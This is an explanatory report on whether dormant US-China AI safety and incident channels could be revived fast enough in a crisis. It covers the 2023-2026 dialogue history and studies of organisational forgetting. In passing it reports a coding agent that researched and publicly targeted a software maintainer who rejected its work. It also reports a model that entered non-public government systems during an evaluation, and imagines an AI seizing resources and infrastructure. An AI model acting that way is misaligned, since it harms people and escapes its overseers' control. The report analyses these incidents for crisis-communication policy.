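# Could dormant AI safety channels between rival powers be revived quickly in a crisis?

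## What an AI safety channel consists of and what is lost when it goes unused

An AI safety channel is an agreed way for two governments, or people close to them, to contact each other about the dangers of artificial intelligence. It includes the people and rules at each end as well as the phone or cable between them. Some channels are standing dialogues, in which the two sides meet on a regular schedule. Others are incident channels, which each side keeps so that it can warn the other of a serious AI accident and answer its questions. Incident channels are modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

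Rival governments open channels like these and then let them lapse. The official US-China dialogue on AI met once, in Geneva in May 2024, then lapsed until September 2026. Whether a lapsed channel could be revived in time to help in a crisis depends on what it consisted of, because some parts can be restored much sooner than others.

### The five parts

A working channel needs a line, people at each end, a shared technical vocabulary, permission to use the line, and rules for what to send and how to reply.

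The most familiar part of a channel is the line between the two sides. The US-China defence hotline, which dates from 2008, is a procedure for arranging calls. One capital requests a call between senior officials on encrypted equipment, and the other has 48 hours to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

Each end of a channel needs a contact point, a named office or official who must answer. For AI, that contact must also understand the message. Elmgren and Koh (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, argue that the existing US-China lines lack anyone with the expertise to describe an AI incident and judge how serious it is. They propose pairing diplomats with technical staff. The State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government,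 and the Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, China's lead AI regulator.

Without a shared vocabulary, two sides can badly misunderstand each other. A senior official who had taken part in unofficial US-China talks told DefenseScoop (2024) about a session on acceptable error rates, in which a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". The Americans took that to mean a one-in-four chance of an accident and could not believe it, though the Chinese official may have been joking. The two governments also use different names for AI. In September 2026 the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term for AI, short for super intelligence, while the Chinese government's version of the same sentence has "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. That mismatch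 is harmless because everyone knows what the two terms refer to, but a disagreement over what counts as a loss of control would not be.

The person who answers a call needs permission to speak. According to Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), Chinese officials below the top do not want to talk to Washington until the leadership has consulted and settled on a response, which may take days or longer. A junior official who spoke sooner would risk being accused of foreign influence. AI adds another difficulty, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both governments, the people who can evaluate a model mostly lack the power to make decisions about it, while those who have that power mostly lack the expertise.

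The rules settle which events deserve a message and what the receiver does next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests one set of criteria on ten incidents, sorting them into those to escalate, those that merit an alert and those to discard. Under these criteria, an alert is enough for an AI coding agent that, on its own initiative, researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and escalation is warranted for a network of websites linked to Russian military intelligence that seeded the training data of AI models with propaganda. Elmgren and Koh would keep the second case off a US-China line, since they want other mechanisms to handle hostile acts by states. Both positions are defensible, and two governments that had not settled the point beforehand would have to argue about it during the incident.

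As late as mid-November 2026, official statements had not specified who would staff the new US-China incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Forms of dormancy

A channel is dormant when two governments have stopped using it for meetings or messages but have not formally abolished it. Channels become dormant in several ways, and each removes different parts of the channel.

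When a government suspends a channel in protest, it withdraws permission to use the channel but leaves nearly everything else in place. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues. Elmgren and Koh point out that China never formally suspended the defence hotline, but the line became effectively unusable. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi met and their governments announced that a range of dialogues would resume. The following February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's call. Leaders can restore permission to meet in an afternoon, but permission to answer in an emergency is separate, and the November announcement evidently did not include it.

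A change of government does more damage, because it removes people. The American delegation in Geneva came from the National Security Council and the office of a State Department special envoy. Neither the channel nor the envoy's post survived the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats ran the channel and no institution with technical capacity and authority over advanced models had a stake in it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case, and a new administration with little interest in the talks would have produced the same result.

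Other channels lose their staff without any political break. Freeman and McFarland describe how cuts hollowed out the Wilson Center and the US Institute of Peace, two institutions funded by Congress that had long held exchanges with China. Both worked at the Institute before it closed, so they are not neutral on the point. Technical offices can lose people too. Asia Society recounts that the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI in April 2026, four days into the job. Whoever next tries to use such a channel may reach the right office but find no one there who remembers what the channel was for.

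A channel can also become outdated as technology changes, even if it is otherwise in good order. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, warned that measures built around current AI capabilities would stay relevant for no more than a few months. A channel might have a tested line, experienced staff and full permission, but a reporting form with no category for the coding agent that targeted the software maintainer. Nuclear hotlines had much less of this problem because a missile launch meant roughly the same thing from one decade to the next.

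These conditions can accumulate, as they did for the Geneva dialogue, which lost its American staff when the US government changed and then missed more than a year of new models. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without an official conversation on the subject.

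### Official and unofficial talks

Rival powers may still be talking when their official channels are silent. Diplomats sort contacts by who takes part. The State Department's *Formal diplomacy* defines Track 1 as government-to-government diplomacy through formal channels. The US Institute of Peace defines Track 1.5 as talks between outside experts and government officials attending in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 involves unofficial representatives only. These categories can overlap in practice. The talks in DefenseScoop's story were nominally Track 2, but the man who gave the 75 per cent figure was an official.

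Unofficial (Track 2) dialogues on AI grew while the official (Track 1) channel was dormant. ChinaTalk reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 such unofficial dialogues between China and the West. One of them, run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, covers AI and national security and has lasted seven years, outlasting the Geneva channel. Edelman, one of its American participants, told Brookings that the dialogue relies on mutual interest because there is no trust at the government level.

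Unofficial talks can preserve relationships between people and some common vocabulary, though it is doubtful how much of that vocabulary is technical. China-US Focus notes that most participants in Track 2 dialogues on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. Unofficial talks cannot authorize anyone to answer for a government, but they can become official, as the 1993 Oslo negotiations between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization did when they moved from Track 2 to Track 1.

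### Revival time and crisis time

Reviving a dormant channel means restoring it to the point where a message gets a competent and authorised answer, which takes more than reconnecting the line. David Sedney, the former Pentagon official who negotiated the 2008 defence hotline, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up American test calls and accepted holiday greetings with thanks. When a call was about anything sensitive, he said, they replied that they would check with their leadership, and nothing followed, although the line itself worked.

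A dormant channel is useful in a crisis only if its revival time is shorter than the crisis time. Revival time runs from the decision to reopen the channel until it can produce such an answer. Crisis time runs from when a government learns of an incident until it has to act, whether by retaliating, shutting something down or asking for help.

Some repairs can go on side by side. Technicians can test the line while each government names its staff. Other steps have to queue. Nobody can agree on technical terms before there are technical people to agree on them, and rules about which incidents to report are empty until both sides mean the same thing by an incident. Permission that holds for future emergencies comes last, because a leader can hardly delegate the answering of messages that no one has yet described. If *l*, *p*, *v*, *r* and *a* stand for the time needed to restore the line, the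 people, the vocabulary, the rules and the permission, then roughly:

revival time = max(*l*, *p* + *v* + *r*) + *a*

Suppose, with made-up figures, that repairing the line takes one day, appointing people two weeks, agreeing on vocabulary two months, agreeing on rules a month, and getting permission a week. If the line is repaired while the other four steps happen one after another, revival takes 111 days, and repairing the line in an hour would save no time.

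The formula also shows why it matters how a channel went dormant. After a short protest suspension, *p*, *v* and *r* are close to zero, leaving only the line and a political decision, but after a change of government all three may be large. Unofficial talks can shorten *p* and *v* in advance.

A channel can be revived faster if it only has to carry a simple message. A leader can authorise one particular message without any standing rules, and a message such as "this was an accident" needs little vocabulary. Revival then takes only as long as restoring the line or getting permission, whichever is slower. Freeman and McFarland relay Ruhl's suggestion for shortening this further, a text-based line on which a junior official could confirm receipt without giving a formal reply. The sender would know that the warning had arrived, but not how the other side had interpreted it.

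Even a quick revival may be too slow. Ruhl imagines a highly advanced AI system in a third country that starts gathering resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and supposes that Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to act together. Xiao worries about a more ordinary case, in which one side has little time and little information to tell a technical failure from an attack. In either case, a consultation in Beijing that lasts days would be too slow, even without the time needed to find a technical expert. But nobody has yet timed a real AI crisis between the two powers, and one that unfolded over weeks would leave time to repair much of the channel.

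### Does a crisis build contact or prevent it?

Some people doubt that much of this preparation matters. They argue that governments facing a common threat will start talking quickly whatever came before, and that without a threat they will not bother. Freeman and McFarland report the argument that only a crisis on the scale of the Cuban one could bring about robust communications between Washington and Beijing. There is some historical support for this view. The 1963 hotline followed that crisis, and negotiations for the first presidential phone link between the United States and China began after the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. AI may be repeating the pattern on a smaller scale. Elmgren and Koh think that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a powerful new model, helped to shift the Trump administration's approach to AI risk and also worried Chinese specialists. Singer (2026),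 in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thought that talks could succeed this time where earlier ones had failed. Those who doubt the value of preparation can add that the lines Washington spent years negotiating mostly went unanswered when it wanted to use them, so the preparation achieved rather little.

The opposing view is that a crisis is the worst time to build contact. Many of the American experts described in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* hold that warning and reporting systems cannot wait until after a catastrophe. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say that the United States and China need a habit of talking. Godek and Elmgren (2026), in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, describe a standing dialogue that would develop shared definitions, exchange information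 routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. All of that takes repeated meetings, and in a crisis the officials involved are busy, suspicious of each other, and sometimes under orders to stay away in protest.

The historical cases fit this second view better than they first appear to. The phone link that came out of the 1996 confrontation opened in 1998, too late for that crisis but in time for later ones. The best example of quick contact under threat is from the autumn of 2020, when China's military feared an American attack before the presidential election and General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reassured his Chinese counterpart over the defence hotline. Fear made Beijing willing to permit the call, and permission was what was most often missing. But the line was already twelve years old, and Freeman and McFarland give part of the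 credit to Track 2 contacts who had passed Chinese worries to the Pentagon. Milley's message was also easy to deliver, since a promise not to attack needs no technical vocabulary. A warning that thieves have stolen an advanced model, with an account of what it can do and how to contain the copies, would need a great deal of technical vocabulary.

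## How the US-China AI dialogue lapsed and was restarted, 2023 to 2026

The official US-China dialogue is the clearest case of an AI channel between rivals that went dormant and was restarted. Its dates give a rough measure of how long a restart takes when the leaders are on good terms and there is no emergency to speed it up.

### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both wanted to continue. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and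 the Chinese objected to US limits on AI chip sales.

The two governments had sent different kinds of officials. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. Both worked on technology as a security problem. Beijing gave the lead to the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which handles overall relations with the United States, with the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration in supporting roles. Asia Society points out that neither government put its arms controllers in charge, although the Chinese foreign ministry has an arms control department.

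Geopolitechs attributes this mismatch to a difference of purpose. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks. A channel valued mainly as a sign of good relations is less likely to survive when relations turn bad, because the government has a reason to break it off. Beijing broke off military dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The mismatch was also a practical problem, because a Chinese diplomat would have had to pass an American specialist's question about testing to another ministry.

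### Lima and the lapse

The two governments agreed to hold a second round, Geopolitechs reported at the time, but it never took place. Biden stayed in office for eight months after the Geneva meeting, so the change of administration cannot fully explain the lapse. The timing also weakens Asia Society's explanation that the dialogue lapsed because it lacked technical institutions behind it. That lack may explain why nobody in the next administration fought for the dialogue, but the dialogue had already stalled while the offices that ran it still existed.

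Biden and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva meeting for that statement. That may be right, but the Geneva meeting took place six months earlier, and leaders can agree on one sentence of principle without prior technical talks.

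After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the State Department envoy's post disappeared, and the Geneva channel with it. According to Geopolitechs, many people expected the new administration to restart a safety dialogue, but it was lukewarm about the idea, and its AI negotiations with Beijing were mostly about chips and computing power. Outside experts from the two countries kept meeting, but officials did not meet to discuss AI risks again until 20 September 2026, 28 months after Geneva.

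The Lima statement outlasted the offices. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, was still proposing to build on it by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed procedures for assessing risk. In mid-2026 Asia Society counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It probably lasted because the two leaders stated a principle and gave nobody a task, so it did not depend on any particular official staying in post. It would be of little use in an emergency because it includes no contact point or procedure.

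### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped bring Washington back to talks with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that Mythos had been a sudden jump in capability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He said the two AI superpowers would start talking and would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, also cited Mythos as evidence that AI risks had become a global problem.

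Chinese interest in talks predated Mythos, however. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. The model seems to have mattered most in Washington, where interest in talks had been missing.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Four days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that they had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House made no matching announcement. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, though he also said he wanted some. Bessent listed the coming AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements and said they could start within four to eight weeks.

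### Four months to the first meeting

The talks began after 18 weeks. In July, two months after the summit, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two governments were planning to meet in September, with Bessent leading for the Americans. Officials had yet to settle the dates, participants or agenda. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, who told Reuters that he expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most advanced. If he was right, officials still lacked a common vocabulary two years after Geneva.

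The two governments had agreed in principle to talk about AI but had not yet met when an AI incident involved them both. According to the Washington Examiner, the Trump administration responded to a hacking incident linked to China by pressing Anthropic to cut off worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An AI channel might not have changed this response, because a government has little wish to share details with a country it suspects of hacking, and Washington could already complain through ordinary diplomatic means. Still, the episode shows that two governments cannot count on four quiet months to rebuild a channel.

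On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who runs trade negotiations with the United States, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that the two sides concentrated on trade and AI. In the Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the AI exchanges were part of consultations on economic and trade issues, so AI returned to the official agenda as one subject in a trade meeting.

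Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. Kelly and colleagues note that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met, so the negotiators had probably settled the idea earlier, perhaps in New York. The governments confirmed the line and the dialogue in writing on 25 and 26 September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

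Both governments wrote of establishing a dialogue rather than resuming the Geneva talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put the "next round" in November, so Beijing apparently counted the New York talks as the first. The word "revival" therefore slightly overstates the continuity. The 2026 dialogue has a new name and new people in charge, and its incident line has no predecessor in the Geneva talks. Geneva did set a precedent and led indirectly to the sentence agreed in Lima.

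### The incident channel after September

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and to set up a direct way of alerting each other to serious incidents. In September, Trump had agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing had committed itself to less in public. Its summary mentioned AI's risks and benefits but, as EconoTimes observes, listed neither testing before release nor human authority over important decisions, both of which Bessent put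 on the agenda.

A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced staffing, procedures or what would count as a reportable incident. The last is probably the most serious omission. EconoTimes mentions a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, an American official would have had to decide whether this was a serious incident, and a Chinese official whether to believe that it was an accident. Without an agreed threshold for reporting, each would have had to guess how the other would decide.

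As far as is publicly known, neither government has sent an alert through the channel. That is weak evidence about whether the channel works, because there may have been nothing to report, and a government that had sent a warning might well keep it secret.

It is also unclear whether the round promised for November took place. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November", while the Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews quotes beside it, has "in November". Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the exchange to mean the next meeting between Trump and Xi. They met on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and discussed AI. If a round means a meeting of officials responsible for AI, evidence of one is missing. The governments had announced no date for such a meeting two days before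 Trump and Xi met, and the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes none. Officials may have met without announcing it.

The Shenzhen meeting produced a reported understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the opening of an offensive. Either would go beyond the Lima statement, which concerns nuclear weapons alone, but the Lima wording came from a formal White House statement and this one from a television interview. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that,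 nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

### The expertise-authority gap

For the 2026 talks, the American lead moved from the National Security Council and the State Department to the Treasury, and the Chinese lead moved from the foreign ministry to a vice premier. Soon after the Beijing summit, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, said the trade negotiators were coordinating AI issues because they met relatively often and had a stable way of communicating. The two governments had let their AI channel go dormant, and they resumed discussing AI through the trade channel, which was still in use.

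The new leads have more authority than their predecessors, but they did not close the gap between expertise and authority. Bessent has the president's mandate to run the trade negotiations. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, and Asia Society credits his network with influence in the state planning commission. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI there. But neither the Treasury nor a trade delegation is an obvious source of technical skill. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player on AI and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

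On the American side, the gap is clearest at CAISI, the model-testing centre. It has more expertise on advanced models than any other part of the government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let it evaluate theirs. But these arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or stop a release. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The Energy Department has separate expertise. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear proliferation risks in a top-secret setting. The National Security Agency has plenty of influence within the government, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for a first conversation with China.

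An executive order of 2 June tried to coordinate some of this. It set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the government encourages developers of models that qualify, called "covered frontier models", to submit them for up to 30 days of testing before release. The scheme is voluntary and mostly about cyberattacks, so it would do little to help an official judge a model that had escaped its operators' control. No American agency is yet responsible for deciding when a model's abilities should trigger a government review.

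China divides this work among several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and requires security assessments of them, the industry ministry handles technical standards, the planning commission oversees infrastructure and investment, and the security ministries and armed forces have their own interests. None of them specialises in evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes unveiled in February 2025. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. If CAISI wanted a single counterpart, it would have to pick one institute; otherwise it would have to deal with all of them. According to Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have so far had little serious contact with China's AI safety specialists, even at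 international meetings that both attended.

In an emergency, the gap would slow both governments. If technicians at CAISI discovered that a widely used model was behaving dangerously, they would first have to persuade someone with the authority to warn Beijing. The warning would then go to a Chinese official who has authority but cannot assess it, and who would have to find a laboratory that can. The official could reply only after the laboratory reported back. Beijing's reply would therefore require three handovers between technical and political staff, and each would be slow because the officials had never worked with the technicians.

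It is not publicly clear whether either side brought technical staff to New York. Asia Society suggested watching for Zeng Yi in the Chinese delegation. He is a scientist who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI. His presence would mean that Beijing had begun sending technical experts along with senior officials.

### How fast was the restart?

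The dates allow a few simple calculations.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi's decision, November 2023 | Geneva talks, 14 May 2024 | 6 months |
| Geneva talks | New York talks, 20 September 2026 | 28 months |
| Trump and Xi's decision, 15 May 2026 | New York talks | 128 days, or just over 4 months |
| New York talks | Incident channel announced, 25 September 2026 | 5 days |
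| Incident channel announced | 17 November 2026, with no public staffing or threshold | 53 days |

Starting the dialogue from nothing took six months, and restarting it took four. If the Geneva talks had left behind many contacts and agreed terms, one would expect the restart to have been faster. Even the two months saved may be due more to the trade negotiators already knowing each other than to anything left over from 2024. But this compares only two cases, and in both the pace depended on how much the leaders cared.

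A restart could take less than four months. The New York talks fell three days before Xi's state visit, which suggests that the date was chosen to fit the summit schedule. Officials in 2026 were arguably not trying to be quick, and they could have met much sooner if they had had an urgent reason. The announcement of the incident channel came five days after the New York talks, which shows how fast two governments can agree on a principle when their leaders are about to meet.

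By 17 November, 186 days after the Beijing summit, the two governments had still not announced the staffing or the threshold. The earlier formula, which used made-up figures, allowed about three and a half months in all for people, vocabulary and rules, and the real case has already taken longer. The governments may well have settled these points in private, since this is a security channel. If they have not, goodwill between the leaders has not been enough to produce working rules in six months, and getting the leaders' permission, which came first, was easier than agreeing on the details.

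Conditions in 2026 were also unusually favourable. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging in Shenzhen, and Trump speaking of a "very special relationship". Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and the leaders still met and talked about AI. That is mildly encouraging, since Beijing had protested against chip controls in Geneva too. But chip disputes are routine between these two governments. The American balloon case suggests that Beijing might stop answering in a more serious crisis, such as a suspected AI attack on a power grid.

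The link to the trade talks also has drawbacks. The Fudan analysts expected it to pull the AI dialogue towards trade matters such as export controls. The dialogue could also suffer if the trade negotiations go badly, because the officials who restarted it run both. In September the two leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, and its future now seems to depend on their next meeting, due in Miami in mid-December.

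## How fast organisations and working relationships lose what they do not use

The 2026 restart was only two months quicker than the first start, and different people led it, so it gives little idea of how much had survived from Geneva. Diplomats do not keep records that would show this. Economists have measured this kind of loss in shipyards, aircraft plants and ambulance services, where they could count the output and see what happened when work slowed down. Their estimates range from no loss to a quarter of an organisation's experience every month.

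### The forgetting model

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that the labour, materials and overheads needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time a factory's total output doubled. Economists call this relationship the learning curve. Its original form measures experience by total output, which never falls, so an aircraft built fifteen years ago counts as much as one built last month, even if everyone who worked on it has since retired.

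Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, who studied American shipyards of the Second World War in a 1990 paper, changed this by letting experience wear away. Let *E*ₜ be the organisation's stock of experience in month *t*, and *q*ₜ the new experience it gains that month. The retention rate, *λ*, is the share of last month's stock that survives into this month. Then:

*E*ₜ = *λE*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

Experience here is just a count of past work, in ships, aircraft or ambulance runs, with older work counting for less. If *λ* is 1, nothing fades and the equation turns back into the old learning curve. If work stops altogether, *q* is zero, and after *n* months the organisation has:

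*E*ₙ = *λ*ⁿ*E*₀

The half-life is the number of months, *h*, at which *λ*ʰ equals one half. Taking logarithms gives:

*h* = ln 2 ÷ (−ln *λ*)

An organisation that keeps 90 per cent of its experience from month to month loses half of it in 6.6 months and three-quarters in 13 months.

By the same equation, if an organisation keeps working at a steady pace of *q* a month, its stock settles at *q* ÷ (1 − *λ*), where the monthly gain equals the monthly loss. With *λ* at 0.9, that is ten months' worth of work, whether the organisation has existed for five years or fifty. A long history therefore adds almost nothing once the work stops, because the stock at that point reflects only the recent pace.

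In a learning curve, the hours an organisation needs to produce one more unit are proportional to 1 ÷ *E*ᵇ, where *E* is its stock of experience and *b* measures how much experience helps. If *b* is small, the organisation can lose most of that stock and hardly slow down.

### Shipyards

The wartime yards got much faster at building Liberty ships, cheap cargo vessels of a standard design, but Argote, Beckman and Epple found that the yards also forgot fast. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a 2025 book in which the physicist César Hidalgo puts the researchers' estimate of the loss at 15 to 25 per cent a month, a half-life of roughly two and a half to four and a half months. At that rate, a yard that stopped for a year would have kept between 3 and 14 per cent of its experience.

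Peter Thompson doubted the data and went to the US National Archives for the original records. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), he showed that estimates of learning change once one allows for the yards' investment in equipment. Some of the extra speed had also reduced the ships' quality. His *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) controlled for the mix of ships each yard was building, and concluded that the rate of forgetting was much smaller than earlier work had reported and "may well be zero".

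Hidalgo gives Thompson's range for knowledge loss as 3 to 6 per cent a month, and infers that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6 per cent, when the loss would take 11 months, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years.

The mix of ships would matter because hours per ship go up when a yard switches to an unfamiliar type. An economist who does not know about the switch and uses a model with a forgetting term will attribute the extra hours to forgetting. Any estimate of this kind is liable to count other problems from the same period as forgetting too. Similarly, if officials return to a diplomatic channel after two years to discuss a harder subject and make slow progress, it would be easy to conclude wrongly that they have forgotten how to talk to each other.

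### Aircraft

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labour that went into each one. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* analyses that record. At first, labour per aircraft followed the learning curve closely, falling as total output grew. By the 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production, direct labour had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first one took. Then it started to rise again, although Lockheed was still adding to its total output, and reached a second peak with the 181st aircraft in March 1980.

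Benkard considered the ordinary explanations. Machinists struck in the last three months of 1977, but production was already very low and the peak came more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on its payroll through the slump, its worst figures would have come when output was lowest, but they came when output was high again. Forgetting fits better, because output had swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and a manufacturer that lays off workers in a slump often cannot rehire the same people. Adding one forgetting term to the learning curve cut the model's total squared error from 12.9 to 2.9.

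In Benkard's preferred estimate, Lockheed kept 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next, or 61 per cent over a year. He considered even that loss high and attributed it partly to staff turnover and partly to the slow production line, where workers repeated some tasks only rarely.

That version also allowed for a change in the product. In 1978 Lockheed introduced the -500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout. It was built on the same production line as the other TriStars, but only about 70 per cent of the experience gained on one type carried over to the other. When Benkard left this out of the model, the estimated forgetting rate was too high, as one would expect from Thompson's criticism of the shipyard estimates.

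### Ambulance crews

*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) examines whether organisations forget because people lose skills or because people leave. Factory data cannot separate the two causes because they show only the whole plant's output. The study instead uses ambulance records from Mississippi, which identify the paramedic on every run. It measures performance by the time from the call to arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes for injured patients. Dispatchers send the closest crew, so the results are not skewed by the best paramedics getting the hardest cases.

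One study built up each paramedic's history from about 613,000 runs between 1991 and 2005, and estimated its effect on the later runs. Ambulance companies kept about 70 per cent of their experience from one quarter to the next. At that rate, they lose 11 per cent a month and have about a quarter left after a year.

The table puts these estimates on one scale. The last column applies them to a gap of 28 months, the time between the Geneva and New York talks.

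| Estimate | Monthly loss | Half-life | Left after 12 months | Left after 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, Argote, Beckman and Epple, high | 25% | 2.4 months | 3% | 0.03% |
| Shipyards, Argote, Beckman and Epple, low | 15% | 4.3 months | 14% | 1% |
| Ambulance companies, David and Brachet | 11% | 5.8 months | 24% | 3.5% |
| Shipyards, Thompson, high | 6% | 11 months | 48% | 18% |
| Aircraft, Benkard | 4% | 17 months | 61% | 32% |
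| Shipyards, Thompson, low | 3% | 23 months | 69% | 43% |
| Shipyards, Thompson, no forgetting | 0% | none | 100% | 100% |

Small differences in the monthly rate of loss become very large over 28 months. An organisation that loses 25 per cent a month has almost none of its experience left, while one that loses 3 per cent still has nearly half. That range is too wide to use in planning a channel.

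Another reason not to rely on the last column is that both estimates come from organisations that slowed down, lost some people or had a few quiet weeks, but never stopped working. Lockheed kept building TriStars throughout the period Benkard studied, and the ambulance companies kept answering calls. Applying the estimates to a complete stop of more than two years assumes a constant monthly rate of loss, and the rate might change. The people most likely to leave may go early, after which the loss would slow down. Or an office may stay together for a year because its staff expect another meeting, and then be broken up.

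### Losing experience and losing performance

What an organisation can still do depends on *b* as well as *λ*. In the two studies with detailed data, Lockheed forgot more slowly than the ambulance companies, but its performance suffered far more from forgetting.

By Benkard's estimates, each doubling of Lockheed's experience cut the labour per aircraft by 35 to 40 per cent. If the company had stopped production for 28 months and kept 32 per cent of its stock of experience, its next aircraft would have needed at least twice as many hours of labour as before the break. Experience makes much less difference to a paramedic's speed. According to David and Brachet, 50 per cent more experience saves about 40 seconds a run, so a paramedic whose modelled stock of experience fell to a quarter would take about two minutes longer on a 36-minute run.

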